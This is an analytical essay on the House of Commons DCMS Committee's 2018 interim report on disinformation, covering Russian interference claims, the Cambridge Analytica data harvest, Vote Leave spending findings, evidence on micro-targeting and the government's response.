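# The House of Commons 2018 interim report on disinformation and 'fake news'

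## How an inquiry into false news turned to data and elections, 2017 to July 2018

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018) is the interim report of a British parliamentary inquiry into false and manipulative political material online. Eleven MPs from three parties, chaired by the Conservative Damian Collins, published it on 29 July 2018. They set out to study made-up news stories, but by the time they reported, their main subject was the use of personal data to reach voters in private. They concluded that democracy was "at risk" and that British law no longer suited the digital world.

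The committee is a House of Commons select committee, a small group of MPs. Most select committees follow one government department, and this one follows the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Select committees choose their own inquiries and may look beyond their department to other matters of public interest. They invite witnesses, and if an invitation fails, they can order a person in the UK to attend or hand over papers. They cannot make law. The government must respond to each report in writing, normally within two months, but does not have to follow its recommendations.

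### The inquiry changes course

The inquiry opened in January 2017, lapsed with the general election that June, and started again in September under a new committee. The terms of reference were those of a media inquiry, covering what fake news is, where biased but legitimate comment becomes propaganda, how false stories affect public understanding and journalism, whether people respond to them differently depending on age or background, and whether online advertising had made them profitable.

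The inquiry turned to data and elections in March 2018, after Carole Cadwalladr in *The Observer*, along with the *New York Times* and Channel 4 News, accused the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica of misusing data that an academic's app had taken from Facebook users. The allegations raised questions about the use of data in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and the committee devoted its next hearings to them. It left much of its original remit, including the role of advertising, for a later report.

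The inquiry was unusually large, with twenty oral evidence sessions (two of them informal), 61 witnesses, more than 3,500 questions and over 150 written submissions. One session took place in Washington, the first time a select committee had held a public, live-broadcast hearing abroad. Members also exchanged evidence with parliamentary inquiries in the United States, Canada and the European Parliament, sometimes during a hearing.

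### Witnesses who stayed away

Facebook was the committee's most frustrating correspondent. Between October 2017 and June 2018 the committee had fifteen exchanges of letters with the company and questioned its executives at two hearings. It asked about users' data, foreign interference and "dark ads", online adverts whose content and targeting only the advertiser, the platform and the recipients know. In paragraph 61 the committee complained that Facebook gave the minimum and routinely held back relevant information unless members expressly asked for it. The committee therefore kept asking Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to appear. The publications list on UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* page has a letter to him from October 2017 and three more from the autumn of 2018. He never came, and the committee could not compel him because, as Collins later told the Commons,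 a committee can summon a foreign national only while that person is in the country.

The committee wanted Dominic Cummings, who had directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the EU, to answer other witnesses' allegations about the campaign. On the same day, it ordered both Cummings and Alexander Nix, the former head of Cambridge Analytica, to attend. Nix came, but Cummings refused. According to Hansard (2019), the official record of debates, the committee reported his refusal on 5 June 2018, and two days later the whole House ordered him to promise, by 6pm on 11 June, that he would appear by 20 June. He ignored that order too, and on 28 June the House referred the matter to the Committee of Privileges, which considers alleged contempts of Parliament.

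One of Cummings's reasons for not giving evidence was that the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign money, was investigating Vote Leave. He also said, in BBC News' *Vote Leave's Dominic Cummings 'in contempt of Parliament'*, that he had offered to give evidence under oath and MPs had ignored him. Collins seems to have the better legal argument, since Cummings was not personally under investigation and the committee had already handled the same difficulty with another campaigner, Arron Banks, by avoiding matters before the Electoral Commission. Collins added that Cummings had also wanted the MPs to take an oath before they questioned him.

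The Committee of Privileges found Dominic Cummings in contempt in *Conduct of Mr Dominic Cummings*, published on 27 March 2019. On 2 April the House formally admonished him, the only penalty he received. In July Boris Johnson became prime minister and made Cummings a senior adviser, an appointment that one MP called a disgrace (Hansard, 24 July 2019). The Cambridge law professor David Howarth told Parliament in *Enforcing against Contempts of Parliament a modest proposal* that admonishment does not deter. Cummings had leaked the interim report days before its official release, according to European Sources Online's entry *Disinformation and 'fake news'*.

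### What the committee meant by "fake news"

In paragraph 11 the committee listed six types of material that people call fake news, drawing on a parliamentary research briefing and on First Draft, an organisation that works on misinformation:

- *Fabricated content* is completely false.
- *Manipulated content* distorts genuine information or images, for example with a more sensational headline.
- *Imposter content* impersonates a real source, for example by copying a news agency's branding.
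- *Misleading content* misuses information, for example by presenting comment as fact.
- *False context* surrounds accurate material with something untrue, as when a headline does not match its article.
- *Satire and parody* present humorous falsehoods as if they were true, and may fool readers by accident.

The phrase "fake news" is of little use to a regulator because it covers both invented stories and jokes. Claire Wardle of First Draft told the committee that nobody could begin to discuss regulation without first being clear about meaning. Donald Trump and others had also used the phrase for accurate reporting they disliked, so it had come to describe any statement a reader disagreed with. The committee therefore asked the government to drop the phrase and put forward agreed definitions of "disinformation" and "misinformation", which it did that October. Disinformation is false or manipulated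 information that someone spreads deliberately to deceive, either to cause harm or for political, personal or financial gain. Misinformation is false information that someone spreads without meaning to deceive.

The committee itself used "disinformation" more loosely than this. In paragraph 160 it applied the word to a Russian effort that included "hyper-partisan content", which need not be false. It was similarly loose in paragraph 12, where it followed the list of six types with two further worries, deepfakes and micro-targeting. A deepfake is audio or video in which a real person appears to say something they never said, so it fits easily among the fabrications. Micro-targeting, the sending of different messages to small groups chosen by data about them, is a method of delivery that works as well with true messages as with false ones.

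Micro-targeting became the centre of the report. Its summary calls "the relentless targeting of hyper-partisan views", aimed at people's fears and prejudices, "arguably" more invasive than obviously false information. This is plausible, because a reader can check a false story and a fact-checker can correct it in public. An accurate but inflammatory message about immigration, shown only to people identified from their data as anxious about it, contains nothing for a fact-checker to correct and may never come to a critic's notice. But the committee did not compare the two harms. Its figures for the effect of targeting, in paragraph 110, came from SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent group, which sold the service.

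### The argument that democracy was at risk

The case is spread over several chapters. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People increasingly learn about the world through social media instead of television, print or radio. In February 2018, 79% of the UK population had Facebook accounts.
2. Platforms earn their money from adverts, so they need people to keep looking, and they reward whatever is most engaging. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of the industry's methods, compared scrolling through a feed to playing a slot machine.
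3. Campaigns can use the platforms to send political messages to chosen individuals in private, where rivals, journalists and regulators do not see them. Election law grew up around leaflets and billboards.
4. Hostile states, Russia above all, use the same tools to spread division and distrust.
5. Therefore people whom voters cannot identify can influence elections through channels that nobody outside can inspect, and democracy is at risk.

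The points about news habits, business models and secrecy were fairly solid. Facebook itself conceded in June 2018 that it had no reliable way of telling which adverts on its system were political. These points establish exposure. If "at risk" means only that, the conclusion follows even if no hidden advert ever changed a vote, since the secrecy would also prevent anyone from finding out. But the committee went further in paragraph 4, calling the political impact of data-driven targeting "profound" without offering any measurement of votes. Its claim that something had already gone wrong in Britain relied heavily on evidence about Russia, which needs more care than the committee gave it.

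### How much Russian activity was there?

In paragraph 162, the committee wrote that researchers at Swansea University and the University of California, Berkeley, had identified 156,252 Russian accounts tweeting about Brexit, which posted over 45,000 messages "in the last 48 hours of the campaign". Its footnote cites a Reuters story about a *Times* story about a paper that had not yet appeared, and somewhere in that chain the timing was misreported. Newshub (2017), reporting the same *Times* article, placed the messages in the 48 hours "around" the referendum. Langfitt (2017) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the accounts produced about 39,000 tweets on the day after the vote. If the two counts cover the same activity, more than four-fifths of the messages came after the vote, too late to influence it.

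The word "Russian" is a larger problem. According to The Economist's *Russian Twitter trolls meddled in the Brexit vote. Did they swing it?*, the researchers picked out users who tweeted about the vote in English but gave their language as Russian. That test would catch a Russian speaker in Riga or London as readily as an employee of the Russian state, so the total of 156,252 accounts is not a count of Russian agents. Some of the accounts do look suspicious. Twitter later suspended nine of the ten most active, and Tho Pham, who co-wrote the paper, told the *Times* that the bots among them were deliberate and had influence. But the accounts sent only 45,000 messages in all, fewer than one for every three accounts.

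Other researchers started with accounts that Twitter had itself tied to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St Petersburg company that ran fake social media profiles, and their counts are far smaller. The Economist cites an Oxford study that found 416 tweets about Brexit from such accounts among 23 million, and an Edinburgh study that found 3,468 among 62 million; in both, about 80% came after the vote. *For Whom the Bell Trolls* (2018) found a similar number, 3,485 tweets from 419 accounts, and adds that most of these accounts posed as Americans, which suggests that Britain was a secondary target. These totals are minimums because they include only the accounts Twitter had identified.

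The committee also relied on evidence about Russian state media. A communications agency, 89up, had counted 261 anti-EU articles by the broadcaster RT and the news agency Sputnik in the six months before the vote, and reported that their anti-EU content had a larger potential audience on Twitter than that of either main Leave group. *Partisanship, Propaganda and Post-Truth Politics* (2019) found 7,103 tweets related to RT and Sputnik and 3,200 Brexit tweets from Russian troll accounts. Two misleading claims by British politicians appeared in 4.6 times as many tweets as the first group and 10.2 times as many as the second.

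Facebook gave even smaller figures, telling the committee that the IRA had bought three adverts before the vote, for $0.97. Pressed again, it replied in June 2018 that the agency had spent about $463 on adverts shown in the UK since January 2015. The earlier figure covered only the regulated referendum period, from 15 April to 23 June 2016. It therefore excluded spending such as the roughly £66 for anti-immigrant adverts aimed at Britain, Germany and France in October 2015.

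Both sums exclude unpaid posts, which was a serious omission. In the American election of 2016, by the committee's account, Russian adverts promoted 120 Facebook pages in a campaign that reached 126 million people, so money spent on adverts is a poor guide to that kind of operation. Facebook also searched only among IRA accounts that it had already identified in its American investigation, so it could not have found a separate team working on Britain. The question in the committee's paragraph 170 was about spending by "Russian agencies", in the plural, but the answer covered only one.

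The Twitter figure is based on far too broad a search, and the Facebook figures on hardly any search at all. Together they are consistent with a modest Russian effort, much of it after polling day. Leave won by more than a million votes, and these figures come nowhere near showing that Russia produced that margin.

### Arron Banks and his money

Banks, an insurance businessman, paid for much of Leave.EU, the main unofficial Leave campaign. The committee put his donations at £8.4 million, reportedly the largest in British political history. Three people had approached the committee with information about emails between Banks and the Russian embassy. Based on emails it had seen, most of them unpublished, the committee said Banks had met Russian officials many times between 2015 and 2017. It said the meetings involved possible deals over gold mines and the diamond company Alrosa, and that confidential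 documents had gone to the Russian side. It accused Banks and his spokesman, Andy Wigmore, of misleading it about the number of meetings.

Banks denied having travelled to Moscow in 2016 and showed the committee photocopied visas from 2014 and 2015. Wigmore had told reporters at the time that Banks was in Russia, but now said he had been teasing them in response to a think-tank paper that named Leave.EU campaigners among the Kremlin's helpers. The committee pointed out that the paper came out in November 2016, after those exchanges. Wigmore had named the 2014 sale of the firm NewLaw Legal as the source of the money. Banks insisted that he had owned shares in the firm, which was disputed. He has consistently denied taking Russian money. The committee said Banks had failed to satisfy it that the money came from within the UK, but did not say the money was Russian. The headlines went further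 than this finding.

The Electoral Commission took up the question and passed it to the National Crime Agency. On 24 September, the National Crime Agency (2019) reported that it had found no evidence of any offence under electoral or company law. It said Banks had borrowed the £8 million from Rock Holdings, an Isle of Man company he ultimately owned, and was entitled to do so and to pass the money on. It had received no evidence that any third party had funded the loans or that Banks had acted for one. The agency had examined banking records that the Electoral Commission had not used, so its finding should carry more weight than the suspicions of 2018. Banks called the affair an attempt to undermine Brexit and said he would sue the Electoral Commission (Kentish, 2019, *'No evidence' Brexit campaign Leave.EU committed any crimes, National Crime Agency concludes*).

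The embassy meetings were not part of that referral, so the agency did not rule on them. openDemocracy's *National Crime Agency finds ‘no evidence’ of crimes* reports a different complaint from the Electoral Commission, that the decision let overseas funds into British politics. The Isle of Man is outside the UK. On this reading, the law had a gap and Banks had broken no rule by using it.

### Whether anyone in government had looked

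In February 2018, Facebook's policy director Simon Milner told the committee that the British authorities had given the company no intelligence reports of Russia using Facebook to interfere in the referendum. Members thought this disingenuous, because Facebook had investigated Russian interference in the US under pressure from the Senate, not after a tip from American intelligence.

In July 2020 the Intelligence and Security Committee, a separate body of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies and can see secret material, published *Russia*. It asked whether the government had checked for an attempt to interfere, and left aside whether Russia had affected the referendum result, which it thought difficult if not impossible to assess. It concluded from the written evidence that ministers and officials "had not seen or sought evidence of successful interference". MI5, the domestic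 security service, had at first answered its request for evidence with six lines. The agencies said that DCMS was responsible for disinformation, but DCMS said its role was largely confined to policy and did not extend to assessing hostile states' campaigns. The Intelligence and Security Committee had received no assessment of Russian activity made after the referendum, whereas American agencies had produced one within two months of the 2016 presidential election.

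The Intelligence and Security Committee asked for such an assessment, with a public summary. The Chester Standard reported that the government refused. PoliticsHome quoted the government's formal reply that it had "seen no evidence of successful interference in the EU Referendum". Kevan Jones, a Labour member of the committee, had already explained the lack of evidence by saying that no one had asked for the work to be done.

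## What the report found about Facebook data and targeted political advertising

The committee had better evidence about data than about Russia. Christopher Wylie, a former employee of SCL, had given it a signed contract and internal papers, and several of the people involved had testified. It used this evidence to work out how an academic's app had turned Facebook profiles into files on American voters. Its suspicions about how British campaigns had used data were harder to prove, and later investigations supported only some of them.

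### From a paid survey to a voter file

The route described in paragraphs 102 to 110 began with Facebook's "friends permissions" feature. Between 2010 and 2014, it let developers collect data about people who installed their apps and about those people's friends, without the friends' knowledge or express consent.

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, founded a company called Global Science Research (GSR) in spring 2014 and used the feature while Facebook was closing it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, set out the timing in an October 2020 letter to Parliament that ended its own investigation. Facebook restricted apps' access to friends' data in April 2014 but gave existing apps a grace period. In May Kogan asked to keep his access beyond it. Facebook refused, but left the app running. On 4 June GSR signed its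 contract with SCL, which stated openly that the method relied on an older app working under Facebook's old terms. The work then went as follows:

1. GSR set out to recruit about 200,000 people to complete an online survey for $3 or $4 each. SCL covered the cost, between $600,000 and $800,000.
2. Participants had to install the app before they could collect their money. It copied information about them and their friends, including the pages they had "liked".
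3. For the participants, Kogan had both survey answers and likes, so he could model which likes went with which personality traits.
4. He applied the model to the friends, who had taken no survey but whose likes he now held.
5. GSR and SCL matched the resulting scores to named voters by name, date of birth and location. The contract covered eleven American states, and SCL paid GSR £230,000 for the predictions.
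6. SCL used personality profiles to target adverts before the midterm elections of November 2014. For a political fund supporting candidates backed by the former diplomat John Bolton, it aimed different adverts at five personality groups.

Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people, or 435 for each of 200,000 participants. The ICO put the number of app users nearer 300,000, which lowers the average to 290. Both averages are plausible numbers of Facebook friends, though the typical friend list was probably longer because different participants had friends in common. SCL paid participants less than one cent for each person whose data the app collected.

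The app collected data on 87 million people, but SCL received much less. According to the ICO, the data Kogan passed on covered about 2.1 million American voters in autumn 2014 and eventually about 30 million. At least a million of the 87 million were British, although Facebook counted only 1,040 app users in Britain by one measure and 1,765 by another. Many of the British people affected may have had a friend abroad who used the app.

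The accuracy of the personality scores is disputed. The contract promised predictions nearly as consistent as a person's own answers on retaking the test, and better than the guesses of friends and family. Kogan later told the committee that likes were not a particularly accurate guide. The committee replied that he had certainly thought otherwise when he signed, and pointed to a 2014 paper by his Cambridge colleague Michal Kosinski that called likes "highly predictive of personality". The ICO, which examined SCL's models and internal messages, reached a conclusion closer to Kogan's later view. It found that the models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone new. Some SCL staff doubted the results and worried about what their bosses were saying in public. The company had advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230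 million Americans, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration.

The final step, the use of the data in campaigns, is the least certain. The ICO found that the data was probably collected for targeted political advertising, and it suspected that some of it was used in the 2016 presidential campaign. It could not establish which of Kogan's data SCL had used in any particular campaign.

### Facebook's responsibility

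Facebook blamed Kogan, saying he had agreed to use the data only for academic purposes and had lied. It called his work "a scam—and a fraud". The committee agreed that Kogan knew he was breaking the rules, but held that the breach had started with Facebook, which had built a system for giving developers data about users' friends and then lost control of how developers used it. Kogan said he did not think the rules applied in practice because Facebook never enforced them. Sandy Parakilas, who worked at Facebook for 16 months in 2011 and 2012, could not remember any audit of a developer's data storage during that time. He left two years before Kogan collected the data, so his evidence concerned Facebook's general practice rather than Kogan's case.

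Later evidence about the data supports the committee. In April 2017 Alexander Nix, then head of Cambridge Analytica, signed a certificate telling Facebook that SCL had permanently destroyed everything it had received from Kogan. The ICO later recovered material that included what looked like extracts from the data. It also found data in private Gmail accounts that appeared to come from GSR and SCL.

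Facebook's executives also did not mention Kogan when they testified in February 2018, although members asked them about developers and data harvesting. About six weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg described Kogan's actions as a "breach of trust". The company almost certainly knew about them in February, since *The Guardian* had reported the harvesting in December 2015 and Facebook had held Nix's certificate for ten months.

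In July 2018 the ICO announced that it intended to fine Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, for lack of transparency and poor security. To show how small this was, the committee calculated in paragraph 115 that the 2018 Act would have allowed a fine of £315 million, based on 4% of an annual turnover of $7.87 billion.

That calculation contains two mistakes. Four per cent of $7.87 billion is 315 million dollars, which the committee printed as pounds. And $7.87 billion was Facebook's revenue in 2013, according to Meta's results for that year (Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021). That was the last full year before the harvest, but the committee did not give this as a reason for using it, and it was imagining the new Act in force when the ICO's investigation began in 2017. Meta's results show revenue of $40.65 billion for 2017, and 4% of that is $1.63 billion.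 At the exchange rate used in *Facebook posts strong results* (Mobile Marketing Magazine, 2018), the maximum fine comes to about £1.14 billion. The committee's point was therefore stronger than it realised, although the ICO might have asked for far less than the maximum.

Facebook appealed against the £500,000 fine, then withdrew the appeal under a settlement and paid in full on 4 November 2019, without admitting liability. The US consumer protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, approved a $5 billion fine in July 2019. That was £4 billion, according to Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes*, or 8,000 times the British fine. Meta settled a class action by users for $725 million in 2022. A settlement with several American states in August 2026 included another $459 million connected with the scandal, according to Smalley (2026), *Meta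 on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*.

The $25 billion in Smalley's headline is a penalty for misleading the public. New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection law over what Facebook had told users about their control of their data, misuse by outside developers, misinformation and hate speech. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports that in September 2026 a jury found the company had lied wilfully on 26 occasions. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) gives the number of violations as 43,899,720, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of about $219 billion. Judge Francis Mathew cut this to $25 billion on 21 October, or roughly $570 a violation. Some of the statements had nothing to do with Cambridge Analytica, so only part of the sum concerns Kogan's data, even indirectly.

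Meta said it would appeal, and legal experts told Knauth and Novak Jones that it had a strong case for reducing the penalty (*Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, 2026). The judge's findings of fact matter more for the committee's argument than the size of the penalty. After the scandal broke, Facebook had promised users a "comprehensive" investigation of apps. Smalley reports that the judge, Mathew, found Facebook knew at the time that it could neither carry out such an investigation nor enforce deletion, largely because it had kept poor records and failed to vet developers. This finding is close to what Parakilas had told the committee eight years earlier, and Mathew had seen evidence of what Facebook knew internally.

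### Dark ads and lookalike audiences

Kogan's method depended on a feature that Facebook was already withdrawing. Campaigns could get much of the same benefit from tools it sold to any advertiser, without taking data out of Facebook.

A campaign might give Facebook a list of its supporters' email addresses. Facebook finds the matching accounts, groups them into a "custom audience", and then looks for other users with similar data. The campaign pays to show adverts to these other users, called the "lookalike audience", but never learns their names or sees the data Facebook used to choose them.

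Vote Leave gave personal data to AggregateIQ (AIQ), a Canadian advertising company. The Information Commissioner's Office confirmed that AIQ used the data to build lookalike audiences with Facebook's standard tools. AIQ also built one custom audience from visitors to a Vote Leave website and sorted voters by how persuadable they seemed.

Lookalike audiences troubled the committee because Facebook was guessing people's political interests and selling access to them on that basis. Someone who had joined Facebook to see family photographs had not obviously agreed to this. The secrecy of dark ads added to the concern. The committee quoted the Electoral Commission's point that even the voters who receive these ads do not know why the campaign chose them or what it spent. A campaign could tell one group that leaving the EU would cut immigration and another that it would bring in more workers from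 the Commonwealth, and neither group would be likely to notice. The Commission added that all this was "perfectly legal".

Nix defended micro-targeting as a service to voters, saying it told them about the issues they cared about most and spared them irrelevant material. Wylie, his chief accuser, thought it could be done ethically if people consented and knew who was addressing them and why. The committee agreed, calling micro-targeting potentially "a useful political tool" when transparent. It objected to secrecy and to the use of people's data for purposes they had not agreed to.

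The committee also heard that Leave.EU had used customer records from Eldon Insurance, a company owned by Arron Banks. Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, said staff at Leave.EU's phone bank had told her they were calling people from the insurance database. Banks called this "a flat lie". The committee described the allegations as extremely serious and left them to the ICO, which in 2019 fined Leave.EU £15,000 for emailing its newsletter to Eldon's customers. The fine established some improper use of Eldon's customer data, but not that Leave.EU had run a campaign from the insurance database.

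### Vote Leave and BeLeave

The spending case depended on an old campaign finance rule about joint spending. In the 2016 referendum Vote Leave, as the official Leave campaign, could spend up to £7 million. Other registered campaigners had their own limits, but anything they spent under a common plan with Vote Leave counted towards its £7 million. Without that rule, a campaign near its limit could get around it by passing money to friendly groups.

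Shortly before the vote, Vote Leave paid £675,315 to AIQ and recorded it as a donation to Darren Grimes, a student who had founded the youth campaign BeLeave. Wylie and Shahmir Sanni, who had worked with Vote Leave, said the two campaigns were not really separate. On 17 July 2018, twelve days before the interim report came out, the Electoral Commission found "significant evidence of joint working" between them. It concluded that Vote Leave should have declared the money as its own spending, which would have put it almost £500,000 over the spending limit. It also found that Vote Leave had misreported nearly £234,501 of spending and left out invoices for £12,849.99.

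The Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000, less than 1% of the campaign's spending limit, and said the amount reflected Vote Leave's refusal to co-operate. It fined Grimes £20,000, the maximum for a single offence. It also referred Grimes to the Metropolitan Police, along with David Halsall, the official responsible for Vote Leave's return. The committee said the findings had vindicated its witnesses.

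In July 2019 a county court judge in London quashed Grimes's fine, in a case that was largely about how he had filled in a registration form. Vote Leave had dropped its own appeal in March 2019, so the regulator's finding that it overspent stands. In May 2020 the Metropolitan Police announced that it would take no further action against Grimes or Halsall, and nobody was convicted of a crime over the overspending.

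In paragraph 150, the committee cited Facebook's evidence that BeLeave and Vote Leave had used AIQ datasets covering the "exact same audiences", and asked for an investigation into whether they had broken data protection law. AIQ told the ICO that a junior employee had made a mistake while setting up BeLeave's account and had corrected it the next day. The ICO found no evidence that the campaigns had shared personal data beyond this error, or that anyone had received adverts because of it. The ICO relied on AIQ's account of the error. Even so, its finding does not weaken the Electoral Commission's case, because campaigns can follow a common spending plan without sharing a database.

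### Cambridge Analytica and the referendum

The ICO concluded in 2020 that Kogan's data "could not have been used" in the referendum, because what he gave SCL concerned registered voters in the United States. This contradicted a widespread belief that Cambridge Analytica had used stolen Facebook data to win the referendum for Leave. SCL and Kogan had apparently considered gathering similar data on British voters in 2014, but the ICO found no sign that they went ahead. Cambridge Analytica's work on the referendum seems to have gone no further than some early analysis of membership data from UKIP, the anti-EU party, on behalf of Leave.EU.

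The ICO had searched 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, so its conclusion deserves considerable weight. Some devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused interviews. But anyone seeking to overturn the conclusion would have to show that SCL obtained a second, British set of Kogan's data that left no trace in that material.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the press had treated a letter of limited scope as an acquittal of everyone, and it was right about the scope. The letter also lists a £40,000 penalty that Vote Leave paid in 2019 and describes evidence of a "very close relationship" between AIQ and SCL, including Facebook bills for AIQ's advertising that SCL had paid directly. AIQ maintained that it was only a software supplier. Byline Times also claimed that informed inquirers had never alleged a connection between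 Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. This went too far, because the committee had spent months looking for one. The interim report had not claimed that Cambridge Analytica ran a Leave campaign, though, and paragraph 123 records that the company pitched to Leave.EU but did not win the work.

### Whether micro-targeting persuades voters

After the 2014 midterms SCL, the committee's only source on the effect of targeting, claimed that awareness of the issues in Bolton's adverts had risen by 39% among people who received them. It also claimed that turnout among voters it had targeted for ForAmerica, a conservative group, was 30% higher than it had predicted. Neither figure is good evidence that the adverts affected voting. People can become aware of an issue without changing their vote, and turnout would exceed a forecast that was too low even without any advertising. In a proper test,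 SCL would have shown the adverts to a randomly chosen part of a group of similar voters and compared them with the rest.

Minali Aggarwal and colleagues ran such a test during the 2020 American presidential election and published it in 2023 as *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout*. An eight-month, $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump in five closely fought states had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump, though the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. These effects are far smaller than 30%, but effects of this size could matter in a very close election.

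That experiment tested a whole advertising campaign, but the committee feared specifically that matching a message to the person makes it more powerful. Ben Tappin and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). They measured in advance which adverts worked best on which kinds of people, then compared targeted adverts with other strategies, including showing everyone the single best advert. Where all the adverts addressed the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the other strategies. This is the best evidence for the committee's concern. But the benefit appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested, and using more than one personal characteristic added nothing, which counts against the idea that a campaign needs hundreds of facts about each voter.

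Later experiments used AI to write the messages, which allows much finer tailoring than SCL could achieve in 2014. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had a language model use participants' personal details to write each of them messages on political issues. Among 8,587 people, the tailored messages changed minds, but no more than untailored ones did. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss politics with chatbots. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point to the change in people's opinions. The way developers had trained and instructed the chatbot mattered considerably more.

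Most of these experiments measured opinions in surveys, where people pay more attention than they would to an advert in a feed, and none tested the adverts of 2016. When the ICO reported in November 2018, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham wrote that "we may never know" whether anyone had been unknowingly influenced in the referendum (reproduced in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics in Political Campaigns*, Society for Computers and Law, 2018). The experiments make a large effect from personality targeting unlikely but cannot rule out a small one, which outsiders cannot measure because they have no record of the campaigns' dark ads.

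## What the report proposed and how the government answered in October 2018

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted a public record of political adverts, so that outsiders could see what campaigns were sending. It also wanted to change how the law treats social media companies, and to make them pay towards regulation and education. Its report listed 53 numbered conclusions and recommendations, many of which looked ahead to a White Paper on internet safety. Ministers had promised this document, which would set out policy before legislation, for later in 2018. The government published its response to the report on 23 October, about twelve weeks after the report came out.

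### Two levies

In paragraph 36 the committee suggested a levy on tech companies to help pay for the ICO. Parliament had just given the regulator power to carry out full audits and impose much larger fines, but the committee doubted that the ICO had the staff to use these powers. Christopher Wylie, who dealt with the ICO's investigators regularly, said many of them lacked a robust technical background. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, founder of the data rights organisation PersonalDataIO, had asked the ICO in August 2016 whether it was investigating Cambridge Analytica. The ICO announced its formal investigation into political data nine months later. The committee wanted the ICO to have engineers at least as expert as those inside the companies. It suggested that "one possible route" to paying for them was the model used by the Financial Conduct Authority, which charges the financial firms it regulates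 to cover its running costs.

Ministers replied that the ICO was already getting more money by another route. In their response, quoted in Johnstone's *Government bans use of phrase 'fake news'* (2018), they said new data protection charges would add over £10 million a year to its income and help it increase its headcount by 30%. They also said it could now offer higher pay. The charges fall on data controllers, the organisations that decide how and why to use personal data. In March 2018, the minister had argued that it was "only right" for such organisations to fund the regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Data Protection (Charges and Information) Regulations 2018 Debate* (2018). The highest annual fee had been £500. The new scale ran from £40 for the smallest organisations to £2,900 for the largest, according to the government consultation *Data protection fee regime proposed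 changes* (2024).

This only partly answered the committee, which had already considered higher pay and was "unconvinced" that it would be enough. The new charges were under way before the report came out, but the committee did not mention them when it argued for more money.

The two sides also disagreed about who should pay for the ICO. Under the government's scale, Facebook would owe £2,900, which is no more than a supermarket chain would owe and about a ten-millionth of Facebook's 2017 revenue. The committee's comparison with banks is also flawed, because the FCA supervises the industry that pays for it, whereas the ICO also supervises schools, hospitals and shops. A levy on tech companies alone could leave them paying for investigations of everyone else. A much higher band of the existing charge, for companies holding data on millions of people, would have avoided both problems.

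In paragraphs 246 and 247 the committee proposed a levy on social media companies to pay for education. It would fund an online programme developed by charities, digital literacy lessons as part of personal, social, health and economic education, and a permanent public campaign about data rights and political messages. The committee wanted digital literacy to rank alongside reading, writing and maths.

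Some of the reasoning came from the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, who told the committee that people still rely on a false claim to some extent after someone corrects it, which is a reason to teach them before they meet the claim. He also described an Australian study in which the 8% of people who completely rejected climate change thought that half the population agreed with them. The committee hoped that pupils who understood how a feed selects its contents would be harder to mislead. It had shown a need for education, but it cited no trial in which such lessons had worked.

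The committee did not give a rate for either levy, say what it would be charged on, or set a size below which a company would be exempt. A levy on profits would miss a large platform that was losing money, while a levy on British revenue would need rules for adverts sold through another country. A charge per user could fall on a small hobby forum. It is also unclear which companies would pay. Paragraph 246 refers to "social media companies", but paragraph 247 refers to "the tech company levy", and the committee had defined tech companies to include internet service providers.

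The government rejected a new tax on social media firms, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs round on ministers over response to proposals on tackling fake news*. Ministers later refused a House of Lords committee's request for such a tax, citing existing literacy initiatives (Wiggin's *Media Literacy*). The ICO charges were a real alternative to the levy in paragraph 36, but they did not benefit schools.

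### Neither platform nor publisher

Under the European rules then in force in Britain, a company that hosted other people's posts was generally not liable for illegal material until it knew the material was there. A newspaper, by contrast, is legally responsible for what it prints. Social media companies preferred to call themselves platforms, a word that suggests they only carry what others write.

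The committee thought neither "platform" nor "publisher" fitted social media companies. Facebook constantly changes what people see, for example by prioritising posts from friends and family, but it does not commission, pay for or edit those posts as a publisher would. The committee therefore asked for a new legal category with tighter liabilities. The European Audiovisual Observatory overstated the committee's view when it summarised the companies as "more akin to publishers", since paragraph 57 calls them "significantly different" from publishers. Matt Hancock, the culture secretary until July 2018, had told the committee he wanted a new definition, so the idea already had some support in government.

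Under the new category, described in paragraph 60, a company would have to act on harmful and illegal content that users reported and on content it should easily have found itself. If it failed, a regulator or anyone harmed by the content could take it to court. The duty to act on reports was fairly close to existing law. As a British example, the committee cited the Defamation Act 2013, under which a website can become liable for an anonymous user's libel if it does not deal properly with a complaint.

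The duty to find content was the larger change, because a company could be liable for a post that nobody had reported. The committee did not say what counts as easy to find. Software can recognise another copy of a video that a company has already removed, but a new false rumour about a candidate is much harder to identify because someone has to check whether it is true. The committee also left open whether "harmful" included posts that were legal. This is the main question for disinformation, since lying about politics is mostly legal.

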